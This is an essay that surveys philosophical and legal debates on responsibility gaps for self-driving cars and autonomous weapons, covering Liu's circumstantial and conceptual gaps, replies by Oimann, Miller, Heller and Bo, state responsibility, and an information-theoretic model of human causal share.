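In his 2017 article on self-driving cars, Liu compares responsibility to a rope to explain why he worries about overstretching it. A rope looks like one thing but consists of several strands, and its strength depends on the strands and on what it ties together. Responsibility likewise connects a person to an action or a consequence, and its strands are the different concepts that Hart distinguished. People have used these concepts together for so long that they no longer notice the concepts are separate.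 If lawyers stretch the rope too far, it may break, meaning that people may stop taking legal responsibility seriously.

Liu's main test case is a proposal by the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that passengers in self-driving cars should have a duty to watch the road and intervene to prevent accidents. They concede that an idle person is unlikely to stay focused on a risk that might arise once every two million kilometres. Liu adds that drivers in simulation experiments needed up to forty seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings, far longer than a typical accident allows. Some passengers will be too young, ill or tired to take over. A passenger who takes over may cause a crash that the car would have avoided, and then face blame for interfering.

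Most of these difficulties are about capacity, and some look circumstantial, since earlier warnings might give the passenger the forty seconds she needs. But Liu also describes a passenger whose car crashes even though she stays alert and intervenes as she should. So the conceptual gap isn't peculiar to weapons, although a crash is much easier to accept as an accident than an attack on people who have surrendered is.

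The article identifies a further gap, which arises when software distributes risk across many accidents. Liu borrows an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Under a rule that minimises harm, the car hits the one with the helmet, because she is more likely to survive. Any single decision like this may be defensible, but if a manufacturer installs the rule in every car it sells, careful motorcyclists will regularly bear more of the risk. Human drivers decide separately, so their choices need not put the same group at greater risk.

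Liu takes this to an extreme with an imaginary "immunity device" that makes autonomous cars avoid whoever carries it. Society might first give the device to people with rare talents. A market could then develop for devices of different ranks, and a car that couldn't avoid everyone would hit the person with the lowest rank. Each crash could still follow the rules, but poorer pedestrians would bear risks that richer ones had paid to avoid.

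This gap differs from both types in the 2016 chapter, which concern responsibility for a particular harm. Here a court could decide every case correctly and still miss the unfair pattern. The victims might struggle to prove discrimination because nobody intended to disadvantage them and the rule may never mention their group. Liu places the circumstantial and conceptual gaps on a first level and this problem on a second, so he extends his earlier distinction without replacing it.

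Liu proposes a duty of accountability based on risk as a remedy. Those who benefit from the cars, including passengers, programmers and manufacturers, would have to justify their decisions to the people on whom they impose greater risks. Nobody would first have to prove that a particular person directly caused a particular crash. Liu also wants inquiries to ask why a harm happened before asking who did it. The duty would help with the second-level gap, since a manufacturer would have to defend its rule as a whole. It is less clear that the duty would close the conceptual gap, because a manufacturer could fulfil it with an excellent justification and still sell a car that kills someone, the same difficulty Liu found in other duties.

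### From autonomy to networks

Liu returned to weapons in *From the autonomy framework towards networks and systems approach* (2019). He argues that the legal debate has stagnated because it treats autonomy as the defining feature of AWS. This framing places the weapon somewhere between an agent and an object, and leads to familiar questions about control, responsibility and compliance with the law. He proposes viewing the technology as a network or system instead.

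The difference is clear in a group of drones where one detects a vehicle, a second classifies it as hostile, a third calculates the best moment to attack, and a fourth fires. Asking whether the fourth drone is autonomous won't reveal much about why the people in the vehicle died. Liu raised the problem of networks and swarms briefly in 2012 and made it central to his 2019 article. He thinks the autonomy framework raises the easiest legal problems, while the other two approaches lead to "legal mysteries" for which the law has no ready response.

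Liu's 2019 article makes the 2016 distinction less important but leaves its content largely unchanged. The circumstantial and conceptual gaps both belong to the debate about autonomy, so Liu now places them among the easier problems. That need not contradict his view that the conceptual gap will last until theorists reconcile the concepts of responsibility, because a hard problem can still be easier than others. Even closing both gaps completely would no longer be enough to make the weapons acceptable to him. He argues that the network and systems approaches strengthen the case for a moratorium on deploying AWS.

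## The distinction in the autonomous weapons debate, 2016 to 2026

Liu built on the chapter in 2017, but his two types of gap have had little visible influence on later writing about AWS. Oimann's *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023) surveys the philosophical and legal literature on lethal autonomous weapons without citing him, and Miller does not cite him either. Heller (2023), an international lawyer, quotes Jain's chapter on why such weapons will make errors that nobody can fully predict, but in that discussion he does not cite Liu's chapter, which comes next in the same volume.

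One reason may be that, as Oimann observes, writers on AWS seldom discuss the differences between kinds of moral responsibility. Although these writers were not replying to Liu, several made similar distinctions, and some of their arguments, if successful, would close the conceptual gap.

### What counts as a gap

Oimann separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone uses the weapon as a tool for a crime, for example by programming it to target civilians, and that person is responsible. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The no-breach version of Sparrow's surrender case is a hard case, because everyone did their duty and the aircraft still bombed the soldiers.

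The lost-evidence version, in which someone was at fault but nobody can prove who, fits neither description. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, compare this to stepping in chewing gum: somebody dropped the gum and deserves a reprimand, but that person is long gone. They call this a problem of knowledge and reserve "responsibility gap" for cases in which no morally responsible person exists. By their usage, much of what Liu calls a circumstantial gap is not a responsibility gap. Liu's broader usage suits lawyers, because a court has to acquit both when it cannot identify the culprit and when there is none.

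Oimann defines the gap narrowly, as existing when it is impossible to hold the weapon's users individually and morally responsible, after the event, for an outcome that the weapon caused. This is close to Liu's conceptual gap. Oimann criticises writers who cite the duties of engineers and organisations to deny the gap. She argues that a duty to design a weapon well does not by itself make anyone responsible for what the weapon later does in battle. Liu had made much the same objection to substituting duties for responsibility for the deed.

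She also points out that AWS blur the line between designing a weapon and using it. Developers now make some targeting decisions that soldiers used to make in the field. A programmer who writes the criteria for a legitimate target therefore takes part in using the weapon, and it may be possible to hold the programmer responsible for part of the choice to attack.

Some writers expect the problem to disappear once engineers can explain a system's decisions. The lawyer Dan Saxon thinks that recordings from autonomous drones could make criminal responsibility easier to establish. Oimann replies that such tools can at best identify what caused an attack, while the open question is who deserves blame for it. Under Liu's distinction both can be right, because recordings would solve the case in which evidence was lost but not the version in which there was no breach.

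She disagrees with Liu about causation. A superior who issues an order is some distance from the result, but moral responsibility still extends up the chain of command. In her view, a weaker causal link therefore does not necessarily weaken responsibility.

Human pilots may also fit Liu's contrast less neatly than Sparrow's case suggests. Oimann describes research by Merel Ekelhof on an F-16 attack with GPS-guided bombs. Other air force personnel plan the mission in detail and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the release area, enters the coordinates and presses the switch when a computer suggests it. If the target turns out to be a hospital, he may have met every requirement of his role and still have dropped the bomb. Someone can therefore fulfil a role and still cause a harmful outcome when no AWS is involved, although this pilot could have refused an order he knew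 to be unlawful.

### The view that these are accidents

Some philosophers accept that nobody is responsible in the hard cases but deny that this is a moral problem. According to Oimann, Sebastian Köhler compares intelligent machines to police dogs and racehorses. A trained animal can hurt someone even when its handler took every precaution, and people call that an accident.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller use the example of a bridge. The bridge must meet a tolerance level, meaning a minimum reliability, and engineers, builders and users each have to do their part to achieve it. If the bridge fails in conditions it should have withstood, at least one person is responsible. But if a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, and protection against such storms would have cost too much, possibly no one is responsible.

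For an AWS, this shifts the question of responsibility to whoever sets the tolerance level. An official who accepts one wrongful attack in every ten thousand missions has decided how much danger surrendering soldiers must bear, and she should be able to defend that number. But she would be defending a policy, and the relatives of those killed in a particular attack would still have nobody to hold responsible for it.

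The comparison with bridges is also imperfect, because most people at risk from a collapse benefit from having the bridge. Enemy soldiers gain nothing obvious from a weapon that might kill them as they surrender, unless it kills fewer of them than human soldiers would. The accident view is therefore more persuasive for a weapon that makes surrender safer overall than for one that only saves its owner money or casualties.

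### Responsibility for a known risk

Lauwaert and Oimann reject the premise that responsibility requires control over events once they are under way. They hold that a person is morally responsible if they were causally involved, made a considered decision, and had the relevant knowledge. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not steer at that moment, but she knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive.

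They argue that a commander who deploys an AWS is in a similar position. She can't know which accident will happen or when, but she knows, or should know, that such weapons may kill civilians. If she goes ahead, she accepts responsibility for that risk and becomes a candidate for punishment. They concede that a gap may remain when the consequences are truly unforeseeable.

This challenges the conceptual gap more directly than an argument about control alone, because the commander in the no-breach version also took a known risk.

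The driver example is weaker than it looks, however, since people blame her partly because they suspect she should not have been driving. Suppose she had been free of seizures for ten years, took her medication and had her doctor's permission to drive. She would still have known that a seizure was possible, but many people would call the crash a misfortune. If they are right, people deserve blame for knowingly taking a risk only when taking it was unreasonable, and the commander in the no-breach version took a reasonable risk.

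Their account of role responsibility leads to an odd result in the same case. They say that someone who meets the expectations of her role can deserve praise for it. The commander could then be praised for her careful preparation and also punished for the deaths.

Lauwaert and Oimann also argue that a gap would not necessarily be a tragedy. If the purpose of punishment is prevention, a programmer may be able to correct the fault without anyone being punished. If the purpose is to affirm the victim's dignity, a funeral can do that too. The first point is plausible, at least where the programmer can find the fault. The second is weaker. By their own account, punishment affirms that the victim suffered a wrong, but a funeral does not do this, since soldiers who die in lawful attacks also have funerals.

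### Miller on joint responsibility

Miller thinks there is arguably no moral gap, although there may be a legal or regulatory one. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible if their decision to deploy it has unjust results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

Miller illustrates this shared responsibility with a drone strike. A soldier reports a man digging, apparently to lay a bomb. A drone crew analyses video of him, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each person performs a separate act, but they all pursue the same end and depend on one another to achieve it. Miller therefore holds each of them responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

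Joint responsibility would bridge Liu's gulf between roles and outcomes if it applied to the no-breach version. But the drone crew meant to kill the man, whereas nobody in the no-breach version meant to kill soldiers who had surrendered. To extend joint responsibility to unintended deaths, Miller relies on what people knew and on a precautionary principle for technology they poorly understand. Someone who ignores that principle is responsible for the bad results, but it is less clear whether anyone is responsible when everyone follows it.

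Because Miller separates being responsible from being blameworthy, he could also reply that the commander and her colleagues are jointly responsible for the bombing even though none of them deserves blame. They would then owe the relatives an explanation and perhaps an apology. That would meet part of Sparrow's demand that someone answer for each death, but a court would have no one to punish.

He proposes redesigning military roles. Institutions can attach new responsibilities to a position, which gives its holder new moral duties. He would prohibit weapons that no human can override after activation. He would allow some weapons that attack automatically but leave time for a human to intervene, and the operator would then be responsible for failing to intervene.

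Miller admits that this becomes difficult when an attack is very fast. A ship facing a squadron of aircraft may have to let its defences run automatically, so the crew's real choice is whether to start them. In a harder case, a suicide pilot approaches a city with a massively destructive bomb, and shooting him down may kill civilians nearby. A person could physically stop the defensive system but would have no time to judge whether they should. This looks like a circumstantial gap because longer warning times would help, but armies cannot always get them.

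### Heller and Bo on mistakes in war

Heller accepts that no human will be criminally responsible for some unlawful killings by AWS. He argues that this counts against the weapons only if the responsibility gap is larger than it is with human soldiers. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. A bombardier has not committed one either if an unexpected wind carries the bombs into a civilian area.

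He also thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty of finding a culprit among many contributors. Suppose an AWS mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did. One person with the necessary knowledge is enough to avoid a gap. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance. These are good answers to many circumstantial gaps.

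The comparison with human mistakes applies less well to the conceptual gap, because the aircraft in the no-breach version made no mistake about the surrender. In a hypothetical war, human pilots would bomb ten groups of surrendering soldiers, four by honest mistake and six deliberately, and courts could convict all six deliberate offenders. If AWS replaced the pilots and bombed only five groups, but nobody could be convicted for any of those attacks, wrongful attacks would fall from ten to five while unaccountable ones would rise from four to five.

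How much that rise matters depends on the purpose of accountability. Heller sees the objection as mainly about consequences, since failing to punish war crimes makes soldiers more likely to commit them. On that view, the rise from four to five matters little unless it makes commanders careless. Sparrow thinks accountability is owed to the victims, so for him the fifth attack matters even if it encourages no others.

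In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo agrees that war already has an accountability gap but objects to treating it as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors cleanly. Armies mostly combine people with AI, as in systems that propose targets for human approval, and each one's errors affect the other's.

Her main example is Lavender, a system Israel has used to identify targets in Gaza. According to a source quoted by *+972 Magazine*, staff spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Lavender is not an AWS, because a human approves each attack, but it is a good test of Liu's distinction. If the procedure required only that check, staff who made it fulfilled their role, but it would be strange to say that they had really decided who should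 die. More time and better information could improve the check, so at least part of this gap is circumstantial.

Bo expects criminal law to adapt by punishing failures to supervise and by relying more on whether people knew of a risk than on whether they intended the harm. Prosecutors could then reach a supervisor who approved targets without looking at them. Liu's objection to duties still applies to a supervisor who looked carefully and had no reason to intervene. Bo also shares Liu's worry about scapegoats, citing research on aviation accidents in which blame stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

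Heller (2025) replied to Bo in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* but did not return to accountability. He thinks a machine can learn to recognise surrender because the law looks for visible behaviour such as raised hands or a white flag. Bo had noted that many states still consider this difficult. If Heller is right, engineers could make wrongful attacks on surrendering soldiers much rarer, though they would also need to ensure that a weapon holds its fire when it recognises a surrender.

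He also concluded that humans should be in the loop when AWS cannot be trusted to obey the law, and out of it when the weapons can be trusted. This is awkward for accountability because the most reliable weapons would have the fewest people supervising them, so it would be hardest to find anyone at fault for their rare failures.

### Responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible for a violation even when no individual is guilty of a crime. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2022) treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the two central legal frameworks for violations involving autonomous weapon systems. Boutin, an international lawyer, calls state responsibility relatively underexplored in the debate about military AI.

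A state is generally responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Its armed forces act on its behalf, so a claimant does not have to show which officer or technician was at fault. State responsibility is therefore a good remedy for the lost-evidence case.

In the no-breach version, the claimant would first have to show that the state broke a rule. The rule on surrender protects anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as having surrendered. The aircraft's software detected the surrender, but no human did in time to stop the bombs. A court would have to decide whether detection by a machine counts as recognition by the state that deployed it. If it does, the state broke the law even though none of its officials did.

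The state would then owe reparation, which can include a formal apology as well as money. Reparation does more than an insurance payment to acknowledge that the deaths were wrongful, which answers one of Liu's worries about compensation, but it doesn't identify a person who deserves punishment. Whether the conceptual gap remains therefore depends on whether the victims are entitled to an answer from a particular person or only from the institution that killed them.

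### Measuring the human contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure something close to the gulf Liu described. They contrast an operator's role responsibility with her causal responsibility, the degree to which her actions influence outcomes. The two can diverge if she lacks the authority to do what her role requires, or if the system is too opaque for her to use her authority well. Even with full authority, she may have little influence because of chance factors in the machine or its surroundings.

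The model uses information theory, in which entropy measures uncertainty. A simplified version of the idea is to ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains for someone who already knows everything the machine did:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is what the machine did, H(Z) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The share is 0 if what the machine did fully determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing what it did does not help predict the outcome.

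Suppose a system recommends attacking half of the possible targets and sparing the rest, and an operator makes the final decision. If she follows its advice 95 per cent of the time, whether it recommends attacking or sparing, H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is about 0.29 bits, so her share is about 29 per cent. If she follows it 99 per cent of the time, her share falls to about 8 per cent, even though every attack still needs her approval.

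Douer and Meyer found that the human share of influence over outcomes is often low, even when people perform major functions. They conclude that policies that keep a human in the loop can be misleading, and warn that operators may be legally blamed for outcomes they barely influenced. This is the reverse of Liu's usual example, since their operator is held responsible for a result only because of her role.

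A causal share is a poor guide to blame, though. In the simplified version, an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, while one who took her responsibility far more seriously, independently checking every recommendation and agreeing each time because it was correct, would have a share of 0.

The share is also an average over many possible events, which is useful for designing a system but not for judging a particular attack. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an earlier model for single events. In that model, each person scores 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made her action decisive. If two officers both order a strike and either order would have been enough, one change is needed, so each officer scores 1/2. The commander in the no-breach version scores 1 because the soldiers would have lived if she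 had not launched the aircraft, and she would score the same if she had launched it recklessly.
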